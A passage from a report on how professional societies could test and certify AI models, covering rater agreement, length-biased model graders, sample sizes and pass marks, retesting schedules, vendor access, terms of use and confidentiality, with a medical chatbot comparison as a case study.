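> effect of everything else = (70.3 + 43.7) ÷ 2 − 50 = 7.0 percentage points

On this estimate, about two-thirds of the original advantage over chance is associated with answer length. Some of that association may be legitimate, because a longer legal answer can contain more useful analysis. Still, I would not read 0.908 as a measure of how well lawyers recognise good legal reasoning.

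Comparisons only rank answers, and the better of two answers may still be dangerous. A society that wants to certify a model therefore also needs an absolute judgment, such as the College's question about whether a report is acceptable. Unlike a simple preference, a rubric also shows which criterion an answer failed.

### How far experts disagree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict, but this can flatter them. Suppose two radiologists each accept 80% of the reports they read. If they did so at random, they would still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

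> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two radiologists agree on 76% of the reports, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.25, or a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. For graded scales, such as one from medical student to attending, weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

The lawyers in JudgmentBench disagreed a lot. When several of them scored the same answer with a rubric, their reliability coefficient was 0.442, which Yang and colleagues call moderate. In the comparisons, a lawyer agreed with the majority of the others 66.2% of the time. Any two lawyers favoured the same quality level only 55.3% of the time, while chance would give 50%. However, they had usually read different versions of the answers, so differences between the texts may explain some of the disagreement.

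Choosing the most senior experts might not help. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience picked the answer that was meant to be better 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, and they may simply have been less impressed by long answers.

High agreement among raters wouldn't prove that they were right, since they might all be responding to length or confident wording. A society should still publish how closely its raters agree, because a small difference between two models means little if the raters barely agree.

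### When can a model do the grading?

Model graders cost much less than lawyers and don't tire. Yang and colleagues gave eight model graders the same work as the lawyers, and all eight did better with comparisons than with rubrics. The table shows how often the lawyers and some of the model graders ranked the intended better answer higher. The last row shows the result of always picking the longer answer.

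| Judge | Choosing between two answers | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Always picking the longer answer | 99.3% | – |

Claude Opus 4.8 appears to be a far better judge than the lawyers, but a grader that only counted words would do better than both. A Claude model also wrote all the answers, and Opus 4.8 may be good at recognising what a related model's answers were meant to do.

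GPT-5.4 did worse than chance with rubrics because of the penalties. It gave better answers more points for what they contained, but it also deducted more from them. Without the deductions, its average scores were higher for "excellent" answers than for "intermediate" ones on 83% of the tasks, up from 37%. Removing the deductions changed the lawyers' scores little, so the same rubric can work quite differently when a model applies it.

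A more relevant test for a society is whether the grader agrees with its experts. The average correlation between GPT-5.4's rankings and the lawyers' was 0.375 in the comparisons and 0.200 with the rubrics. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did better, at 0.611 and 0.242, but its choices were the easiest to predict from surface features such as word count and headings.

A society could reasonably let a model grader replace specialists on a task once the grader agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. The society would need to check this on answers its specialists had already judged, including some long bad ones and short good ones, and repeat the check for each specialty and whenever the grader changed. If the specialists agree with each other only slightly more often than they would by chance, matching them is not enough, and the society should first work out why they disagree.

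### What members and meetings can provide

Expert time is expensive. The lawyers' work on JudgmentBench took about 242 hours, which the researchers valued at $48,500, although some worked for free. A society can ask thousands of members for a few minutes each, and it already knows their qualifications and specialties. Members also come from many kinds of practice, so one hospital's habits are less likely to determine the result. A large membership helps because pooling individual judgments that are only modestly reliable makes the result much more reliable.

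But a conference is a poor place for careful reading. On a phone, a radiologist can miss a subtle finding that they would see on a diagnostic monitor. ACR's contest also rewarded volume. ACR reports that the Pennsylvania chapter won by evaluating 790 cases, and it recognised the five members who had reviewed the most. No prize rewarded a member for spending an extra minute looking for a small pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung). If each case counts as one rating, Pennsylvania alone supplied more than a quarter of the total.

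Volunteers are also a poor fit for long or specialised work. The lawyers could skip tasks outside their expertise, and they skipped the task of summarising a credit agreement 22% of the time. An annual meeting is also too infrequent to keep up with models that change every few months.

For difficult cases, a small panel with better information may be more useful than a large group. For *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (2026), Lim, Lee and colleagues chose emergency patients who had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. Three chest radiologists then rated reports written by five medical models and by radiologists, without knowing which was which. They rated hallucinations and clarity separately from clinical acceptability, and used RADPEER, the College's scale for radiologists to review each other's work.

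A society could combine the two approaches by paying a small panel to decide the correct verdict on a few dozen reports, some with deliberate errors, and mixing these in with the reports that members rate at the annual meeting. Ratings from members who accepted a report with a missed pneumothorax would count for less in the final score. The society could also use the panel's verdicts to check a model that grades reports during the rest of the year.

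## How many cases, what pass mark and how long a result lasts

If a society's panel finds no dangerous advice in a model's answers to 50 lung nodule cases, the model may still give such advice in other cases. A model that gives dangerous advice in one answer out of 50, on average, would have a 36% chance of giving none in the test (0.98^50 = 0.36).

### How many cases it takes

If a model makes a serious error in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent of each other, the chance of seeing no error in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually want that chance to be at most 5%, which determines the number of cases:

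> (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

This gives 299 cases for an error rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Kaur (2026) also reaches the figure of 299 for safety tests of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Under the "rule of three", the upper limit on the error rate after n cases without an error is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommended this rule to surgeons in 1995, because a surgeon whose first 30 operations go well can easily conclude that a technique is safe when the complication rate could still be 10%.

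Here, "95% confidence" means that a model with an error rate of 1% or more would pass the 299-case test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a model that passed has a 95% chance of being safe, since that also depends on how many unsafe models developers submit.

Only cases in which the error could occur count towards the 299. A test can't show whether a model overlooks penicillin allergies unless it includes patients who have them. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) therefore proposes a separate limit for each kind of critical error, such as a wrong amount or a wrong currency, and a system has to meet all of them. A radiology society could do the same for missed follow-up and for findings reported on the wrong side of the body, although one case can sometimes test for both.

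Testing cannot reliably measure how often very rare errors occur. Even 100,000 answers without an error do little to distinguish an error rate of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 200,000, and Kaur argues that testers should look for other kinds of evidence when errors are this rare. Kaur also sets two conditions that adding more cases cannot satisfy. The cases have to resemble what people really ask, and good performance has to carry over to questions outside the test.

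### When one answer is wrong

A single error changes the result quite a lot. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) calculates that, for its own certificate, one failure in 299 cases lowers the success rate the test can support from 99.0% to 98.4%. To still support 99%, the test needs 473 cases if it allows one failure and 628 if it allows two.

If a society finds one error in 299 cases, adding another 174 and passing the model if those are clean makes the test easier to pass than it looks. A model with an error rate of exactly 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing at 299 cases and a further 2.6% chance of passing on the extension, or 7.6% in all. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) makes the general point that a tester who decides when to stop by looking at the results needs a different calculation.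 The simplest solution is to fix the number of cases and the number of errors allowed before starting.

The smallest possible test can also fail good models. A model that errs in 0.2% of cases has one-fifth of the error rate that a 1% limit allows, but it has a 45% chance of failing a 299-case test that allows no errors. *KinyaMed* (2026), a plan for a medical triage test, uses a slightly stricter confidence level and puts the number of cases needed to give such a model at least an 80% chance of passing at 720, or 2,470 if the model's true error rate is 0.5%. A society that doesn't want to turn away acceptable models should expect to write many more cases than the minimum.

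### Why 2,840 ratings count for about 500

All these numbers depend on the cases being independent, and multiple ratings of the same case aren't. At the American College of Radiology's 2025 meeting, members made 2,840 ratings of 117 reports, or about 24 per report. If a report misses a fracture, most of its raters are likely to mark it down, so the 24th rating adds much less information than the first.

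Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. With m ratings per report and a correlation of r between ratings of the same report, it is:

> design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is 2,840 ÷ 117 = 24.3. Without the votes on each report, r is unknown, but 0.2 is a plausible assumption. The design effect is then 1 + 23.3 × 0.2 = 5.7, so the ratings carry about as much information as 500 independent ones (2,840 ÷ 5.7). More reports would have helped a lot, but more radiologists would hardly have helped. With 117 reports and an r of 0.2, even an infinite number of raters would give only as much information as 585 independent ratings (117 ÷ 0.2).

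The main finding, that the radiologists accepted human reports more often than AI ones, survives the correction. If the 500 effective ratings split evenly between the two, the margin of error on the 14.2-point difference is about 8 points, compared with 3 points for 2,840 independent ratings. (The true margin is probably wider, since each radiologist also rated about 25 reports and some are stricter than others.)

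AI benchmarks have the same problem when several questions share a source. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the test was about as informative as one with 1,000 independent questions. A society that writes 75 cases and makes four versions of each should not count them as 300 independent cases.

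### Asking the same question again

Professionals ask similar questions over and over, so they also care whether a model is right every time. If a model answers a question correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will answer correctly five times in a row only 86% of the time (0.97^5 ≈ 0.86).

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of consistency in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, and grouped them into 136 families of four close variants. They ran 18 models six times on every task and estimated how often each model would be right on one try, on four tries at the same task, and on all 16 tries across a family. The column on independent errors in this table is calculated from the single-try score.

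| Model | One try | Four tries, if errors were independent | Four tries, measured | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 91.5% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 87.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 83.5% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 76.1% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 69.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right all 16 times. The measured scores for four tries were much higher than they would be if errors were independent, because a model that fails a task often fails it every time. But a model that failed one version of a task was only slightly more likely to fail another, with a correlation of 0.09 to 0.20. Repeating a question word for word therefore misses many errors that a small change to the case would expose.

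These figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, let alone in a clinic. Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model had failed during development, and none of the tasks requires professional knowledge. They also counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score in the last column by 4.4 points.

Repeated runs can supplement new cases but not replace them. In Miller's worked example, collecting four answers to each question instead of one halves the variance of the average score, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Repeats also allow a stricter claim about serious errors. If a society runs each of 299 independent cases five times and finds no serious error in any answer, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such cases would produce at least one serious error in five tries.

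### How professions set a pass mark

Professions have well-tested ways to set pass marks for people. In the widely used Angoff method, a panel of experts first agrees on what a candidate who only just deserves to pass can do. *Angoff Method*, a guide for exam writers, explains that each expert then estimates, for every question, how many of 100 such candidates would get it right. The organisers average the estimates for each question and add up the averages to get the pass mark. Here is a made-up example with three experts and four questions.

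| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to rescan a 7 mm lung nodule | 80 | 70 | 75 | 75 |
| Which patients the schedule excludes | 50 | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| How to recognise a collapsed lung | 95 | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Which scan to choose in pregnancy | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 |

The averages add up to 285 out of 400, so a borderline candidate would get 2.85 of the four questions right, which makes the pass mark 71%. In modified versions of the method, the judges may also discuss their estimates or look at how real candidates did, according to Oasis LMS's *The Angoff Method and Angoff Score*.

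A pass mark of this kind depends on the content of the exam, not on how many people pass. The North Carolina Office of EMS, which credentials ambulance staff, says that an easier exam requires more correct answers to pass. In the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *SQE1 January 2026 Statistical Report* (2026), the pass mark is 300 on a scale from 0 to 500, and 53% of candidates passed both parts of the exam. The regulator's *The SQE four years on* (2026) reports that first-time pass rates have ranged from 46% to 60% while the standard stayed the same.

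### Why the mark may not transfer to a model

The Angoff method works because the judges have taught and supervised dozens of borderline candidates and know what they are like. Nobody has comparable experience with borderline models, and intuitions about people can mislead. Across 19 types of task, Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. A judge who assumes that a model able to answer the hard questions will also answer the easy ones could be badly wrong.

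Human exams also let candidates make up for weak areas with strong ones. According to NCEES (2026), the council that runs the US engineering fundamentals exam, passing it "does not denote competence in all subjects" but shows an average minimum competency across the whole exam. That is reasonable for a graduate who will spend years under supervision and probably won't practise in every area. A model gets questions from every area on its first day. If a medical model scores 90% overall but fails most questions on pregnancy, its good marks elsewhere don't help pregnant patients.

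A model's errors can also spread more widely than one person's. A colleague may catch the mistake of a radiologist who has learned the wrong follow-up interval, but a popular model that makes the same mistake may give thousands of radiologists the same bad advice on the same day.

A guide to standard setting by AMEE, an association for medical education, says that passing an incompetent candidate may do far more harm than failing a competent one. This applies even more to models because of the scale at which they operate. A society could still use its Angoff panels, but it should instead ask them which errors are unacceptable and how often the profession could tolerate each of the others.

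### Compared with what?

The panel's answer depends on what the society wants to compare the model with, and three standards are common. The sizes in the table are illustrative, and the last two are based on an 80% chance of detecting what the test is designed to find.

| Standard | Example | Rough size of the test |
|---|---|---|
| An absolute limit | Serious errors in fewer than 1% of cases | 299 cases with no errors |
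| No worse than a professional | Both err in 5% of cases, and the test must rule out a model that is more than 2 points worse | 1,470 answers from each |
| Better than no help | Professionals' errors fall from 4% to 2% when they use the model | 1,140 cases with the model and 1,140 without |

An absolute limit is the easiest pass mark to explain and check. But the society's own members may not meet it, in which case the society could reject a model that makes fewer mistakes than they do.

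Comparison with professionals avoids this if the professionals get a fair test. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* reviewed 30 such studies and rated 20 of them at high risk of bias. Fourteen used small test sets. A model can also have the same error rate as professionals but make different errors. If it misses fewer rare diseases but more heart attacks, it isn't a safe replacement for a cardiologist.

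The last standard is closest to real use, because most professionals will read the model's answer and then decide for themselves. Testing it requires a trial in which some professionals have the model and others don't. Existing trials are mostly too small to detect changes in rare errors. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* found 73 randomised trials in medicine, with a median of 100 participants, although a participant may handle several cases. This standard is also the least demanding when the alternative to the model is poor. A model could improve on the care at a village clinic with no specialist and still be unacceptable in a teaching hospital.

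Drug safety researchers sometimes combine an absolute standard with a comparative one. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller that planned to follow 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. The researchers expected a few cases because some patients develop liver problems whatever drug they take, so they also recruited a comparison group. A society could likewise set absolute limits for a short list of dangerous errors and compare the model with the society's members on everything else.

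### When a result expires

A result can go out of date because the model changes, because its settings or instructions change, or because the profession changes its mind.

A model's settings can change its results considerably. When Kelly and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning effort from low to maximum, the share of families in which it was right all 16 times rose from 35.3% to 67.6%. In practice, the model at each setting is a different product, but published studies often leave out the setting. *Frontier Lag* (2026) found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

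New guidelines work the other way. The model stays the same, but an answer that was right in March may be wrong in April.

New models come out faster than researchers can publish studies of the old ones. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) estimates that a model family lasts six to nine months, while a randomised trial takes one to two years from design to publication. In its data, the median age of the tested model was 21 months when the trial was published. In half of the trials, the researchers did not report exactly which version they had tested.

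Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 evaluations from several fields and found that the newest model in each evaluation was a median of 474 days old at publication. Of the studies published in 2026 for which Gabashvili could identify a successor model, 97% came out after the successor's release. Slow journals are only part of the reason, since the median age was already 299 days when the journal received the manuscript and publication took another 137 days.

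Some of the delay is avoidable. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 62% of the randomised trials tested a model family that its developer had already discontinued. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other kinds of research, though there were only 22 such trials. A society that picks a current model and publishes its results within weeks could have a much shorter delay than the journals.

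A society could also design its test to remain usable as models are replaced. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their tasks in July 2026, and the tasks still worked on the 18 models they evaluated, 16 of which came out after that. They could not test another model because Google was already redirecting its users to a successor.

### Rules for retesting

Societies are used to a slower schedule. *The ultimate test*, a 2016 article from NSPE, the US society for professional engineers, describes a thorough review of each professional engineering exam every six to eight years. The following rules would be more realistic for a model.

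- A certificate covers one named version with one set of instructions and settings. A change to any of these requires a new test, even if the developer calls it an improvement. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that later models generally did better, but with so much variation that it advises hospitals to freeze the version and retest before upgrading.
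- When a guideline changes, the society suspends the result for that topic, rewrites the affected cases and retests the model on them. The rest of the certificate can stand.
- Every certificate expires after a fixed period, perhaps six months, whether or not anyone has announced a change.
- Between full tests, the society runs a small check every month. If the rate of serious errors has risen to 5%, 59 cases have a 95% chance of revealing at least one. A single error should lead to a larger test rather than immediate withdrawal, because a model with an acceptable rate of 0.2% would also produce one in about 11% of these checks.
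- Developers get a limited number of attempts, each with new cases. A model with an error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a 299-case test by luck. If its developer could submit ten slightly different versions that were no better, the chance that at least one would pass is 40%.

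## Getting access to the models

A society can limit a certificate to one named version only if it knows which version it tested. With some products it has no way to find out, and with others someone would have to type in all 299 cases by hand.

### Five levels of access

| Access | What a society can test | What it can't see | How to fix the version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | The answers members actually get | Hidden instructions, filters, what the chatbot remembers about the user | Impossible; record the date and settings, turn memory off and finish within days |
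| API | The model, on thousands of cases and with chosen settings | Training data, and sometimes changes behind an unchanged name | Ask for a dated snapshot and test it before the developer retires it |
| Product built on a model | The tool as a hospital or law firm uses it | Often which model is inside and how it picks its sources | Agree on a frozen test copy with the vendor |
| Model before release | The next model, before members start using it | What the developer changes before launch | Record the build number and repeat some cases after launch |
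| Logs or internals | Why an answer went wrong | Whatever the owner withholds | Record a checksum, a code that changes if the model file does |

Researchers mostly use the API because it is cheap and automatic, while most professionals use the chatbot. The two can behave differently. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, notes that a chat interface may add moderation filters and a system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions), which can greatly change the output. Memory also affects the output. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites work in which identical prompts got different responses from plain API calls and from real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions. A society could run its full test through the API and then type 50 of the cases into the chatbot. If the chatbot's answers are clearly worse, the API score doesn't reflect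 the quality of the answers members get.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* warns that many updates happen without announcement, so recording the model's name isn't enough. Asking the same few questions on the first and last day of testing would at least catch a large change.

Some access beyond a model's answers may be easy for a society to get. Papers define the middle level, called "grey-box" access, differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes a limited view of the model's internal states and permission to train it further. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for what an organisation that uses someone else's model typically holds: logs, the instructions in force and the documents the tool searches. A hospital could show those to a radiology college without involving the developer.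 The college might learn from the logs that a wrong answer came from an outdated guideline in the hospital's files, which would be hard to tell from the answer alone.

Testing before release is mostly for safety evaluators, some of whom now work inside AI companies. They want it partly because the safeguards on a released model can hide what it can do. A society usually wants to test with those safeguards on, since its members will use the model that way. The main benefit of early testing for a society would be having a result on launch day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outsiders' access still depends on the developer's discretion.

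### General-purpose models against clinical products

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study by Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin. They compared three general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products for doctors. Both products use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of medical texts and then a language model writes an answer from the results. The vendors don't disclose which models they use, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

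The test had three parts: 500 MedQA exam questions, 500 HealthBench items and 100 queries that doctors had put to NYU Langone's in-house GPT system during their work. Twelve physicians rated the answers to the real queries for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three of them rated each answer. Dennstädt reports these results in *Medicine*, an article on the German technology site heise:

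| System | Exam questions | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google's AI search summaries | – | – | 3.27 |

The general-purpose models did better on all three parts, but the strength of the evidence varies a lot between them. On the exam, Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500. The HealthBench gap is large, but OpenAI made that benchmark, and the three general-purpose models in the study also served as the graders.

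The best evidence comes from the real queries, on which all 12 physicians ranked the three general-purpose models above the two clinical products, according to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026). The physicians agreed much less about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.10 to 0.20, although most conflicting ratings differed by a single point.

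OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with 2.84 out of 4. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general-purpose models. The effect on its average of 3.17 depends on how the physicians scored refusals. If every refusal got the minimum of 1, UpToDate's actual answers would average (3.17 − 0.19) ÷ 0.81 = 3.68, about level with Gemini.

The physicians found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or hallucinations, but 100 queries are too few to rule out a difference. The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots* reports 52 flagged errors for OpenEvidence, including omissions that affected safety, compared with 21 for ChatGPT, 19 for Claude and 8 for Gemini.

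Product and model versions are also a problem. The clinical products' exam scores are identical to those in the preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), for which the researchers queried the products in September and November 2025. They appear to have kept the old exam answers and swapped in general-purpose models from February 2026. This probably doesn't explain the result, since the older general-purpose models in the preprint also scored higher than both products. Still, the researchers could give a dated snapshot for GPT-5.2 but only the month of access for OpenEvidence and UpToDate.

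One peer reviewer called the comparison "fundamentally asymmetric" because the researchers used APIs for the general-purpose models and browsers for the clinical products. The researchers replied that they had no choice because the clinical products offered no public API, and that using browsers for everything would only add more uncontrolled differences. That is a fair answer if the aim is to compare models. But to tell doctors which website to use, the researchers could also have typed the 100 real queries into the three ordinary chatbots, which would have taken only 300 more entries.

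### The vendors' replies and a rival study

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the study. It argued that the general-purpose models had seen the public benchmark questions in training and that HealthBench rewards style. As an example, it said it had lost 20% over an email header. It also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. According to Spichak in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, the company said the researchers had asked for an API to build a competing product and been turned down. The senior author, Eric Oermann, stood by the study and said the team had disclosed its interests as the journal required. The preprint lists among his interests consulting for Google, whose Gemini came first on two of the three parts.

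Wolters Kluwer, which owns UpToDate, replied that the study confused clinical quality with answers that sound complete, and that refusing a risky or vague question may be safer. The second point is reasonable. A society's specialists could check whether UpToDate was right to refuse the 19% of questions that it did.

Three days after the study came out, OpenEvidence approached other researchers about a new comparison. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions from OpenEvidence's users. This time OpenEvidence won, and its share of wins on accuracy exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points. On the same measure, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, while GPT-5.5's share of wins was 21.1 points below its share of losses.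 The researchers had no affiliation with the company and analysed the results blind, but OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the survey.

Each study took its real questions from users of one of the systems it compared. The NYU doctors had chosen to ask a GPT system, and the doctors in the other study had chosen OpenEvidence. People learn what a tool is good at and ask it questions that suit it, so each sample may favour the system it came from.

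The choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, however. Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, and OpenEvidence won on those too, by a smaller margin. The NYU team, using the same benchmark, had scored OpenEvidence at least 14 points below every general-purpose model. The two teams used different graders, different scoring and partly different models, and one reached OpenEvidence through a browser and the other through an API. Nobody can say which of these differences reversed the order. Feng and colleagues also note that OpenEvidence's API gave no version number, so nobody can repeat their test on the same product.

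### Why the clinical products are harder to test

Anyone with a credit card can send a thousand questions to a frontier model in an afternoon. For the clinical products, Oermann told Palmer, "we had to manually sit there and enter every single query" (*Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, 2026). Testing two products on 1,100 items takes 2,200 entries. Some legal research products are just as closed. A society may therefore find it easier to test a general-purpose model than the products its members' employers buy because they are supposed to be more reliable.

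The ARISE research network had the same problem with *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of 1,100 consultation cases in which experts had rated how much harm each possible recommendation could do. ARISE researchers first typed 100 cases into the clinical products by hand and sent each company its own results. They then published sample cases, the grading rubric and their code. After that, OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health gave them API access. UpToDate does not appear in the results.

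On the most thorough test for harm, the four clinical products made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general-purpose models. A society that had read only the *Nature Medicine* study would have missed this difference, and could not have demonstrated it without the vendors' cooperation.

Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, told Palmer that the company would grant access "case by case", provided it could be vocal about how to run the test, and that it would not take part in multiple-choice benchmarks. In September, OpenEvidence announced the perfect score that Bruce reported for its Darwin model on MedQA, a multiple-choice benchmark.

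A medical college has more leverage than a university laboratory because its members are the vendors' customers. It could invite every major vendor to take part on the same terms and publish the names of those that decline.

### Terms of use and safe harbours

Chatbot users agree to terms that typically ban automated queries, attempts to bypass safeguards, and use of the answers to develop a competing product. A society that scripts its questions could break the first rule. Testers who try to provoke dangerous advice could break the second and might lose their account halfway through the test. The third could cause trouble for a society that sells its own AI tool.

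Some software licences also forbid customers to publish benchmark results. Such a term is called a DeWitt clause, after a computer scientist whose database tests annoyed Oracle in the 1980s. Before it starts testing, a society should get written permission to publish its results. It can let the vendor see them early and point out factual errors, but it should not give the vendor a veto, because the vendor could use it to block a bad score.

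In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, under which AI companies would promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith or suspend their accounts. In return, testers would follow rules such as reporting dangerous faults to the company before publishing them.

The law only partly protects societies that test models without a company's permission. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main computer crime statute. But the policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and testing a model's asthma advice may not count as security research. In October 2024, the US government also declined to exempt research on generative AI from the ban on bypassing digital locks. For now, a society's best protection is written permission from each company.

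### Keeping the cases confidential

The most realistic test cases come from real work, but the society usually has no right to share them. They belong to patients, clients, or a developer who doesn't want competitors to see the drawings of a new bridge. Removing names may not be enough, because a rare disease, an age and a town can together identify someone. Feng and colleagues excluded questions that might contain protected health information and had Claude Opus 4.6 lightly rewrite the rest. But rewriting may also remove some of the messiness that makes real questions hard.

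Testing can expose the cases to the developer. Every question goes to the company's servers, where staff may be able to read it and, depending on the terms, use it for training. If the society uses a model to grade the answers, the company that runs the grader receives the rubric too, even if another company's model is being tested.

Public cases can also leak during the test. Vishwanath and colleagues left web search on for the general-purpose models, so a model could in principle have looked up MedQA answers even if it hadn't seen them in training.

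But secrecy makes a test harder to check. The NYU team published its rubric and some sample queries but not all 100, and Wolters Kluwer complained that nobody could reproduce the sample. Publishing the cases also lets a vendor show that a test was unfair. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes an example. After a study found that ChatGPT Health underestimated many emergencies, OpenAI reran the released cases and let the model ask follow-up questions. The model asked them in over 80% of the apparently worrying cases. ARISE chose a sensible compromise by publishing its method and some examples and withholding the other cases.

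Three arrangements could protect the cases that stay secret.

- With a no-retention endpoint, the developer agrees to delete each question once the model has answered it. Some developers offer this to approved API customers. The society has to take the deletion on trust, and if web search is on, parts of the case may still go to a search engine. The arrangement is also little use for testing a public chatbot.
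- In a secure test environment, the model runs on computers that the developer can't look into. This is easy for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers of closed models have good reason to refuse, since a stolen copy could cost them their business. A copy without the usual search and filters is also a different product from the one members use.
- A trusted intermediary, such as a university or a testing laboratory, could hold the cases for several societies, run them and release only the scores. But it still has to send the questions to the developer unless it combines this with one of the other arrangements, and a leak would ruin every society's test at once.

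A society should therefore assume that its secret cases will gradually leak, and add new ones to every round. Comparing scores on the old and new cases can also help it detect leaks. If a model gets 90% of 200 old cases right but only 78% of 200 new ones, the 12-point gap is well outside the margin of error of about 7 points, but the new cases might just be harder. To check, the society can give both sets to some of its members, or to a saved copy of an older model that can't have seen either set.

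## Seals and badges that societies already award

A society that waits for companies to apply for a seal or badge avoids most access problems, because applicants have a reason to hand over documents, open a test account and report updates. Three American health associations run programmes like this, and a fourth lets its members try AI tools themselves. None of the four lists a general-purpose chatbot among the products it has assessed.

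Two of these societies share the initials APA. The American Psychological Association runs the APA Labs Digital Badge programme. The American Psychiatric Association, which represents psychiatrists, who are medical doctors, awards a Seal of Acceptance. The American Heart Association, a charity that also writes guidelines for doctors, tests algorithms through AI TORCH, originally called the AI Assessment Lab. The College of American Pathologists offers its members AI Studio.

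| | APA Labs badge | Psychiatric seal | AI TORCH | AI Studio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Makers of mental health tools | Makers of mobile apps | Developers of heart and stroke algorithms | Nobody; members log in |
| What is examined | Documents and the working product | Information from the developer | Predictions on patient data | Whatever a member tries |
| Who judges | The review firm ORCHA, then an expert panel | The association | The company Dandelion Health, then an expert panel | Each member |
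| Who pays | The applicant | Not stated | The applicant | Not stated |
| What a good result means | Enough "alignment" with the criteria | The app meets the association's standards | A report on accuracy and economic impact | No formal result |
| How many so far | Six when the public library opened | Not stated | A few in the pipeline at launch | – |
| Does anyone fail? | Nobody in the end, as of July 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | – |

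### The psychologists' badge

APA Labs has published the most about how its programme works. The programme began in August 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *APA launches resource library for trusted digital mental health tools*. The first six products in the library were Calm Health, Kai.ai, StarStarter for Anxiety, PepperChat, BrightCanary Parental Controls and Calm's sleep and meditation app.

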